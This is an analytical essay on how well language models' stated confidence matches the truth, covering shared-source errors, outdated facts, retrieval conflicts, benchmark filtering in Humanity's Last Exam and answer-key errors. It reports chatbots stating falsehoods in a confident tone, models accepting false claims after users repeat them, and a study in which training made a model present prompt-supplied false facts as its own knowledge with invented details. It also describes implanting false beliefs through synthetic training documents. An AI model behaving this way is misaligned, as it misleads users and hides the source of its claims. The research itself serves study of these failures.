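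The failure rate may also have been available somewhere the system didn't look. In that case, whether 90% confidence was unjustified depends on how broadly one defines the system's evidence.

The test gives the developer new evidence by revealing the failure rate. Lowering every 90% to 63% would fix the score on this test and on any future test whose questions depend on the gazetteer equally often. But it would make the system underconfident by 27 percentage points in a county with sound records. It would be better to remove the gazetteer from the system's sources or mark it as unreliable.

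### When errors are shared

If the 100 answers were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of 63 or fewer being right would be less than one in a trillion. An evaluator would conclude that 90% was the wrong figure.

The answers are not independent, because they all rely on the same gazetteer. Suppose the system's 90% confidence in the gazetteer's dates reflected a 90% chance that the whole book was right and a 10% chance that the whole book was wrong. A system with justified confidence would then get all 30 questions wrong one time in ten. The evaluator has seen a somewhat unlucky result, so it can't show that 90% was too high.

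The variance makes the loss of information precise. With independent answers, the number right has a variance of $100 \times 0.09 = 9$. With the shared source, it has a variance of

$$70 \times 0.09 + 30^2 \times 0.09 = 87.3$$

This is 9.7 times as large, so the 100 questions give about as much information about the system's accuracy as ten independent ones would. Adding more questions about the same gazetteer wouldn't help. To find out whether systems should be 90% confident in gazetteers, the evaluator needs questions that draw on many gazetteers.

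Whether errors are shared also matters to users, and no single probability shows it. Suppose the county council is about to engrave 30 plaques with the gazetteer's dates, and each wrong date would cost £2,000. The expected loss is £6,000 whether or not the errors are shared. But if they are, the council has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing £60,000. In that case, a £20 call to the archive about one date would also settle the other 29. A system that reported 90% confidence in each date and added that all 30 came from one book would be far more useful than one that reported only the 90%.

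### Misconceptions in the training text

A widely repeated mistake can affect a language model much as the gazetteer affects the system in the example. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false statements. Large training datasets contain many factual errors, and models trained to predict that text may reproduce them. Later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

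An error learned this way tends to be stable. In a small trivia test, Meyer and colleagues found wrong answers that DeepSeek gave in every sample, and the same was true of two of Claude Sonnet's eight errors. Their examples include mistaken claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. If a model's evidence includes what it learned in training, high confidence in such an answer could fit that evidence. But a model can also consistently make an error that wasn't in its training text, so unanimous samples don't establish that the text contained the mistake.

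False claims can also mislead a system while they are spreading. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Answers from several models described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. An answer from one Gemini model falsely stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

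Sometimes the chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's article, so better evidence did change their answers. Other times they kept giving wrong answers after the correction was online, and misleading evidence is a much weaker excuse for these later errors. Fake news sites are also a known hazard, so a system that cites one with full confidence has probably failed to account for a failure rate it could have known. The trial covered only claims that Full Fact was checking, so it gives no error rate for ordinary questions.

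### Why a model calibrated to its text must state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that clean training text would not remove every falsehood from a model's output. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose that half of the posts about lunch in the training text report a lunch that appears nowhere else. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about half of future posts about lunch will report lunches that aren't in the training text. A model that predicts text well must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. As a result, about half of the lunch posts the model generates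 will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{rate of falsehoods} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. $F$ is the number of facts of this kind, and $H$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. With $m = 0.5$, a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 49% of the time.

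The bound assumes a world that doesn't change, training text without errors, and at most one such fact per document. It also assumes that the training text gives no reason to expect one unseen claim more than another. Kalai and Vempala can relax this last assumption, but doing so weakens the bound somewhat. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if one part of this assumption is dropped, an error term grows with the number of documents, and the bound no longer constrains anything once there are too many documents relative to the number of possible falsehoods.

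The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can suggest that a model with well-calibrated confidence is bound to be confidently wrong. The theorem is about a different kind of calibration. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model writes claim $y$, and $p(y)$ the frequency of that claim in the text. The model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, for every $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\big[p(y) \mid g(y) = z\big] = z$$

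This kind of calibration compares the model with what people write, not with what is true. "Paris is the capital of France" may appear in only one document in 100,000, so a model calibrated to the text should write it with a probability of 0.00001, but its confidence that the claim is true should still be close to 100%. Similarly, a model that has just made up a story about someone's lunch could add that the story is almost certainly false. It would have produced a falsehood, as the theorem requires, but its stated confidence would be well calibrated to what is true.

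A model can also avoid the falsehoods if it is not calibrated to its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it predicts poorly what people write. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The theorem also does not require errors about facts that appear many times in the text or that follow from a rule, as in arithmetic.

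Misconceptions in the text create a further gap between the two kinds of calibration. Kalai and Vempala set this gap aside by assuming that the text has no errors. If 60% of the documents on some question give the same wrong answer, a model that matches the text will give that answer 60% of the time. Whether 60% is also calibrated to the world depends on how often answers given by 60% of documents are true. The model would be underconfident on well-documented subjects, where the majority is probably right far more often than that, and overconfident on popular misconceptions.

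Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that although base models are trained only to predict the next token, on ordinary questions they are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, as measured by repeated sampling. They attribute this to the model's ability to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Training models to follow instructions broke this calibration. So did letting them reason step by step, because a model cannot predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Müller and colleagues, however, found that agreement among repeated samples was well calibrated in models trained to follow instructions, so the effect of this training may depend on the models and on how calibration is measured. Either way, good average calibration on trivia questions is little evidence of good calibration on questions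 where most documents are wrong.

### Facts that changed after training

Accurate training text can also become outdated before a user asks about it. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, tested for this among other things. The charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. However, chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

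TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists several outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. The consumer group Which? found similar mistakes in another test. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred users to a pensions advice service that no longer exists.

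A model can often estimate how quickly its information goes out of date, so its confidence in these answers should allow for that, even though the information was correct when it was collected. Suppose the holder of an office changes every three years on average, with the same chance each month. Eight months after a model's training text ends, there is a 20% chance that someone new holds the office. A model that was 99% sure of the name when its text ended should then be only about 79% sure, unless it can check. To work this out, the model needs only today's date, the approximate end date of its training text and a general idea of how long such jobs last.

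Outdated evidence also doesn't explain every error in the study. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A model that gave the right year evidently had access to it, at least on that day. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 and overlooked that the total included 1 August. The sources were accurate and Gemini misused them, so that answer fails the evidence-relative standard too.

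Full Fact judged the answers and how they expressed uncertainty, but the 22 questions don't produce a calibration score. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened. If so, users can't tell from the tone which answers to check.

### Misleading text in the prompt

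Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of four small open models that used passages from Wikipedia. The models' ECE averaged above 0.4 across four sets of questions.

To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported wrong answers. Adding the wrong passages increased ECE by an average of 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other, while stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

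The defence that applies to the system with the gazetteer doesn't apply to these models. The contradiction was in their input, so their high ECE reflects, at least in part, a failure to respond to the evidence.

Liu and colleagues propose that when passages conflict, a model should fall back on what it already knew, because it cannot reliably tell which passage is right. They fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that followed this and similar rules, which improved ECE by 10.9% on the same kind of question and by 8.0% on others. The rule is rather crude by the evidence-relative standard, because an official register still counts as evidence when an anonymous post contradicts it. The rule might still work well for a model that is bad at judging sources.

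Users can also mislead a model by repeating a false claim. Financial Express describes a 2026 University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* that presented models with 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides". GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of them. After 50 repetitions in the same chat, it accepted 18. Across seven models, the rate of affirming false statements ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5, and models were most likely to accept claims with little coverage online.

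When the same person repeats a claim, the repetitions add almost no evidence, so confidence that rises with each one treats a single source as many. All the named models are now old, and the newer ones in the study did much better. Four of the models also corrected every one of these mistaken responses when the researchers presented them in a new conversation, which suggests that the repetition had changed the models' answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

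Some questions mislead because they contain a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that Apple's on-device language model answered such questions confidently instead of objecting or abstaining. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. Of its factual answers, 67.9% were wrong and came with a confidence of 80 or more. A model that is nearly certain of everything would be overconfident even without false premises, so misleading evidence explains little of its score.

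Larger models make confident errors too, including when better evidence exists. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories, among them Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence the researchers had buried. After a provisional review of the marking, about half of the wrong answers still had a stated confidence above 80. The share was higher under the original marking, so the figure depends on who decides which answers are wrong. Confident errors remained common under every scoring method the researchers tried.

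### Implanted false facts

In most of these cases, nobody knows exactly what misled the model. Researchers can control what misleads a model by creating the evidence themselves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, the researchers had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, then trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with ordinary web text.

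The researchers then checked how deep the belief went. They asked the model for code for a smart oven and for estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs, to see whether the false temperature affected the results. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived these tests, and the model's internal activations for them closely resembled those for true statements. Asserting a false fact in the prompt also influenced the model's work, but the effect often collapsed when the other model argued against it.

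The exceptions were statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

This pattern somewhat resembles what a model should believe under the evidence-relative standard. A model that has read thousands of consistent documents about baking, and has no sign that they share one author, has some reason to believe them. The inverse cube law conflicts with everything else the model has learned about planets and orbits, so the same number of documents should persuade it much less. But a reasoner that weighed the conflict properly would have moderate or low confidence in the law in every task, instead of using it in one and rejecting it in another.

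Further training can also make a model accept whatever false fact appears in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each introduced by a special tag that contained the fact. They then put new facts in the tag and measured the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this share rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The beliefs were weaker than those produced by training on a single fact, especially when a user pushed back.

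The original model's answers also often agreed with a tagged fact, but they almost always gave its source. This is useful when the evidence may be bad, because a reader who knows that a claim rests on one line of the prompt can decide how far to trust it. The training led the model to present the claim as its own knowledge, sometimes with invented supporting details.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model still represented the facts as false by measuring how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal activations. False facts in the tag produced a clear signal in the original model, but in the trained model the signal was about as weak as for true facts. They caution that a later stage of training directly rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, which makes good results on that measure harder to trust.

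Although neither study set out to test calibration, an evaluator could use their methods to recreate the gazetteer example in a real model. She could train the model on documents that implant one mistake affecting 30 of 100 questions, then ask for its confidence in every answer. By comparing its confidence before and after training, and on affected and unaffected questions, she could measure how much of its ECE came from the mistake. She could also add to some versions of the documents a clue that they all came from one author, and see whether the model became less confident when given this reason for doubt.

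## What a calibration score shows when the test is selective or its answer key is wrong

The gazetteer misled the system, but the test measured the result correctly. A poor calibration score can also come from how the test's author chose the questions or from errors in the answer key.

### Two models and a filtered test

Two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. Each states 80% confidence every time and gets 800 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who wants a harder test then keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, and B gets 80 of these right. On the new test, A has an ECE of 0.80 and B has an ECE of 0.40, although neither model has changed.

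B's lead over A comes entirely from the choice of filter. Both models missed the same 120 questions, and each missed another 80 that the other answered correctly. If the evaluator had kept the 200 questions that B missed, A would have scored 0.40 and B 0.80. If she had kept only the 120 that both missed, both would have scored 0.80.

The filter raises ECE this much because A repeats its errors and B makes many of the same ones. If A had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly every time it tried, it would get about 160 of the 200 right on a second attempt, and its ECE would return to roughly zero. The same would happen to B if its errors were unrelated to A's.

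Dawid's theorem doesn't cover tests of this kind, because it applies only when the tester picks cases using what was known before the outcome. By the evidence-relative standard, B's 80% is still right on the filtered test, provided nothing in the questions reveals that A missed them. If someone told B about the filter, its evidence would support 40%. As with the gazetteer, if B lowered all its confidence levels to fit this test, it would no longer be well calibrated on the original questions.

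### How Humanity's Last Exam was filtered

Test-makers often filter questions in this way because the best models get nearly everything right on older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example. Its 2,500 expert-level academic questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

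Contributors tried to write questions that models would fail, with prizes of up to $5,000 for the best. They made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and these went on to human reviewers. The questions were therefore selected for model failure twice, first in the writing and then in the filtering, and the exam's creators acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design.

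Each model was asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, and its RMS calibration error was calculated. The table also includes results for later models from the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
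| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50% |

Newer models have lower calibration errors, but the errors are still large. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results dated 1 May 2026 from Scale AI, the data company that built the exam with the Center for AI Safety. GPT-5.4 Pro had an accuracy of 44% and a calibration error of 38%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 51%.

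The marking instructions can inflate these errors. They require the model that marks each response to record 100% confidence when the response contains no confidence figure, so a wrong answer without a figure counts as a completely confident error.

Phan and colleagues originally described confident wrong answers on the exam as "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", a phrase that the *Nature* version leaves out. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 if all its answers were wrong and 100% if they were all correct.

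### How much of the error the filter explains

The filter could account for most of GPT-4o's calibration error or for rather little of it. GPT-4o's results suggest that it stated about 90% confidence on average. The following calculation treats the 70,000 attempts as separate questions and assumes that GPT-4o stated 90% confidence on all of them. If it had answered every rejected question correctly, its accuracy before filtering would have been 57,000 out of 70,000, or 81%. Its confidence would have been only about 9 percentage points too high, and the filter would have created most of the error. But the filter rejected a question even if only one or two of the other models solved it. GPT-4o may have missed many of those questions, in which case it was badly overconfident before any filtering.

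To settle this, the organisers would need each model's answers and stated confidence on the rejected questions. Even those data would cover only the questions that contributors tried, many of which were probably slight revisions of one another.

Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, did about as badly as the models that were. This is some indirect evidence that the exam's questions were hard for models of that generation in general, rather than just questions that a few systems happened to get wrong. Filtering could still have had a large effect, since filtering on A's errors in the example also worsened B's score.

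By the evidence-relative standard, errors are worse if the model could have recognised that the question was difficult. One HLE question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that has retained nothing about this bone has no grounds for 90% confidence, whether or not anyone filtered the questions. High confidence is easier to excuse on other questions, where a model may follow a plausible derivation with a subtle flaw. Developers have also had access to the public questions since early 2025, so later models may have learned to give lower confidence on questions that resemble the exam. That would improve their calibration scores on HLE but not necessarily elsewhere.

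Scale Labs, which hosts the exam's leaderboard, says a well-calibrated model's average confidence on a benchmark should be close to its accuracy. This is true of a model calibrated on that benchmark's questions. A and B show why it can be false for a model calibrated on a wider range of questions when the benchmark includes only the hardest of them.

Stating lower confidence on every question would also reduce a model's calibration error on HLE. Scale AI checked for this when o3 scored better on the exam than its predecessors. On GSM8k, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, o3 was 96.7% accurate but stated only 84% confidence. Its calibration error was 24%, against 4% for the older o1, which stated 100% confidence. At least part of o3's improvement on HLE may therefore have come from stating lower confidence in general, which made its calibration worse on easy questions.

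### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a broader, preregistered test of eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they tended to be overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and got 36% right. On SAT reading questions, it stated 79% and got 93% right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have studied it in people since the 1970s.

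Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies little besides difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can score each answer immediately, and luck doesn't affect the result.

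When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence rises as the best achievable probability falls. For a model that always made the best guess, the slope would be 1 if its stated confidence ignored difficulty and 0 if it fully accounted for it. Claude Haiku 3, which stated 80% confidence on average, had a slope of 0.996. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

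Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A model used to check the responses found clear use of the tables' figures in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers excluded all responses that showed such use, although that left few questions for comparing the reasoning models. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between the two groups suggests that newer models may show less of the effect.

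### A bias or regression to the mean

The hard-easy effect may come from regression to the mean rather than a fault in the speaker. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the effect in people. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. So when accuracy on a question is unusually low, confidence will tend to be low too, but not as low.

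Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 hard questions correctly and a 90% chance on each of 100 easy ones, but can tell hard from easy only 80% of the time. Of the 100 questions that look easy to it, 80 are easy and 20 are hard, so it gets 84 right. Of the 100 that look hard, it gets 66 right. It therefore states 84% confidence on questions that look easy and 66% on those that look hard, which is perfect calibration and the best use of its evidence.

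An evaluator who sorts the questions by their real difficulty gets a different impression:

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 69.6% | 60% | Overconfident by 9.6 points |
| 100 easy | 80.4% | 90% | Underconfident by 9.6 points |

The model isn't biased in either direction. The evaluator sorted the questions using information the model lacked, much as the filter did with A's errors. This could also explain differences between whole tests when someone labels them hard or easy after seeing the results.

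LifeEval is less open to this objection because the question gives the margin of error, and one year is clearly a much harder target than 20. Random noise in a model's confidence doesn't explain the result well either, since errors in both directions should roughly cancel over many questions with the same margin. There is more room for error above 10% than below it, but probably not enough to produce an average of 34%. The chat models' results therefore look like a real failure to use the evidence in the prompt. The reasoning models show much less of it.

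The average overconfidence of 9 points is harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues attribute part of it to the difficulty of the questions they chose, and a set with more easy questions would have reduced or even reversed it.

In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Juslin and other psychologists made a related argument, that much of the overconfidence people showed in earlier experiments came from how researchers picked quiz questions. Someone comparing the populations of two cities might rely on the rule that a city with a top football team is usually the larger one. If the rule works for 80% of pairs, 80% confidence is reasonable. But if a quiz-writer includes many exceptions because their answers are surprising, a person following the rule might get only half of the questions right. The psychologists' remedy was representative sampling, or drawing questions at random from a defined set,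 such as all pairs of large cities in a country.

This argument defends a speaker whose rules work well in ordinary use, but not the chat models on LifeEval, whose confidence didn't match known probabilities. It applies better to HLE, because the contributors were looking for exceptions to whatever the models had learned.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90%, and the key marks a tenth of its correct answers wrong, it scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. More generally, let $p$ be the share of answers that are really right, $e$ the share of right answers that the key marks wrong, and $d$ the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The measured accuracy is

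$$p(1-e) + (1-p)d$$

With $d = 0$, a calibrated model appears overconfident by $pe$. If $e$ is 10%, that is 9 percentage points at 90% confidence but only 5 at 50%, so errors in the key distort the results most for answers that deserve high confidence. An underconfident model that stated 81% and was right 90% of the time would look perfectly calibrated. If a model shares the key's mistakes, $d$ is above zero and some of its wrong answers are marked correct.

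Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. It is marked wrong on all 30 and on 194 of the rest. A test made only of these 224 questions would have a wrong key for 13% of them, compared with 3% before filtering. Human reviewers can remove some of the questions with wrong keys, but HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

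Estimates of HLE's error rate vary with the method. After a first round of corrections, Phan and colleagues asked experts to check a sample of 200 questions and let the question writers respond. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, give or take about 5 percentage points. In biology, chemistry and health the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted.

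The fullest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. For most models, the gain in accuracy on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on questions with a corrected problem or answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, that ratio suggests that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a correction that could affect scoring.

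Calibration improved along with accuracy:

| Model | Error on the original exam | Error after correction | Corrected questions only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 36% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 32% | 59% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 49% | 74% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 46% | 70% → 28% |

The corrections reduced calibration error over the whole exam by 7 to 10 percentage points, so faulty questions and keys explain part of these models' apparent overconfidence, but probably not most of it. Even that part may be overstated, because the review may have found more of the errors that hurt models than of those that helped them. Experts made the final decisions, but models suggested some of the repairs, and repeated failure by strong models could prompt experts to recheck a question. The researchers all work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models,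 which were among those tested.

Some of the defects also seem to have lowered the models' confidence. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, average stated confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The evidence-relative standard requires lower confidence on contradictory or incomplete questions, though a change of two points is small for a question that may have had no definite answer.

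An easy test can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Scale AI attributes some of the remaining errors on GSM8k to wrong labels or faulty marking. These mistakes may therefore account for part of the older models' 4% calibration error on that test, and a model that stated 97% confidence to match its measured accuracy could be underconfident about the arithmetic.

### Choosing the reference population

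Even with a correct answer key and no filtering, a calibration score depends on the mix of questions. The earlier system that was overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history was calibrated overall only because the two subjects were equally common. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) construct a similar case in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, in which a model always states 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time on one group of questions and 95% on another.

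Suppose the weaker group is medicine. If a share $m$ of the questions are medical, overall accuracy is $0.95 - 0.3m$, which equals 80% only when $m$ is one half. In a clinic where every question is medical, the model is overconfident by 15 points. In a general service where a tenth of the questions are medical, it is 92% accurate and underconfident by 12 points, even though its medical answers are still overconfident. If evaluators publish the accuracy for each subject, readers can calculate overall accuracy for their own mix of questions. Few users would match the mix behind the HLE average, in which 41% of the questions are in mathematics and 11% are in biology and medicine.

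Manggala and colleagues try to correct confidence within groups of questions without naming the subjects in advance. A small language model turns each question-and-answer pair into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar pairs. Within each group, the method sorts answers into bins with similar stated confidence, then replaces that confidence with the accuracy observed in the bin. This improved their group-based measure of calibration by around 10 to 40% on five sets of questions. But the method needs marked answers from every group, and they suggest about 50 for each bin.

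No rule fixes how narrow the group of questions should be. A question about a child's dose of a drug falls under medicine, pharmacology and children's dosing, and the model's accuracy may differ across the three. A practical choice is the narrowest group that has enough data and that the system or its user can recognise beforehand.

Reweighting also can't replace questions that a filter has removed. Giving HLE's medical questions more weight wouldn't show how well calibrated a model is on ordinary medical questions, because contributors submitted only questions that the models had answered incorrectly.

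## Which standard current evaluations of AI models apply

AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to express confidence. Researchers' evaluations are mostly narrower and check whether stated confidence agrees with an answer key.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, lists calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to meet an evidence-relative standard by having "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to meet a faithfulness standard by not conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has.

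A model can't always meet both requirements just by choosing its words. If it has misread its sources and become 90% confident that the bridge opened in 1923, stating 90% breaks the first requirement and stating less breaks the second, so it has to correct the belief. The faithfulness requirement also seems to rule out telling the owner of the plaque 80% when the model is 90% confident, even if the lower figure would save him money, though the model could still add a warning in words. Hedging everything wouldn't solve the problem either, because Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

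OpenAI (2025) draws on more standards in its Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave. Under these guidelines, a model should be forthright about its confidence, which is a form of faithfulness. It should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. This is close to the prospective standard, since the same 80% confidence might justify a warning about a drug dose but not about a film's release date.

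In some of OpenAI's examples, the right response depends on the model's evidence. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web, and OpenAI rejects an answer from the 2022 census because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. In another, a user asks for a word's MD5 hash, which is a code that a computer calculates from the text. The hash of "hello" appears widely in programming tutorials, so OpenAI accepts a plain correct answer and considers "If I remember correctly" a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

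OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is based on outcomes, but a model can't apply it without a measure of how much better each result is than the next. The table gives two invented sets of points that both fit the ranking.

| Result | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
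|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −0.2 |

Under the strict marking, a model gets the best expected score by answering plainly above 80% confidence, hedging between 67% and 80%, and declining to answer below 67%. Under the lenient marking, it should answer plainly above 50% and hedge between 10% and 50%. Two evaluators could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking and disagree about whether a model that is 60% sure should answer plainly or decline to answer.

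OpenAI makes one exception to faithfulness. If refusing a question would reveal confidential or dangerous information, the model should respond as if it didn't have the answer. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

These details come from the October 2025 text of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec.

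Under the Spec's defaults, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary language, with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", unless the user or developer asks for figures. Most calibration tests measure stated numbers or token probabilities, which users of these models seldom see.

### Early calibration tests

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), one of the best-known early studies, came from a team at Anthropic. It found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. These tests were outcome-based because they judged correctness against an answer key.

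One part of the study came closer to the evidence-relative standard. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before giving any particular answer, whether they knew the answer to a question. The predicted probability rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, as it should when the evidence improves, but the study did not test whether it rose by the right amount.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) documented the drop in calibration after reinforcement learning described earlier. A before-and-after comparison like this is more robust than a single score because both versions faced the same questions and the same answer key. An unusual choice of questions or a few errors in the key would therefore be less likely to explain the difference. The comparison still provides little evidence about the confidence that GPT-4 expressed in words.

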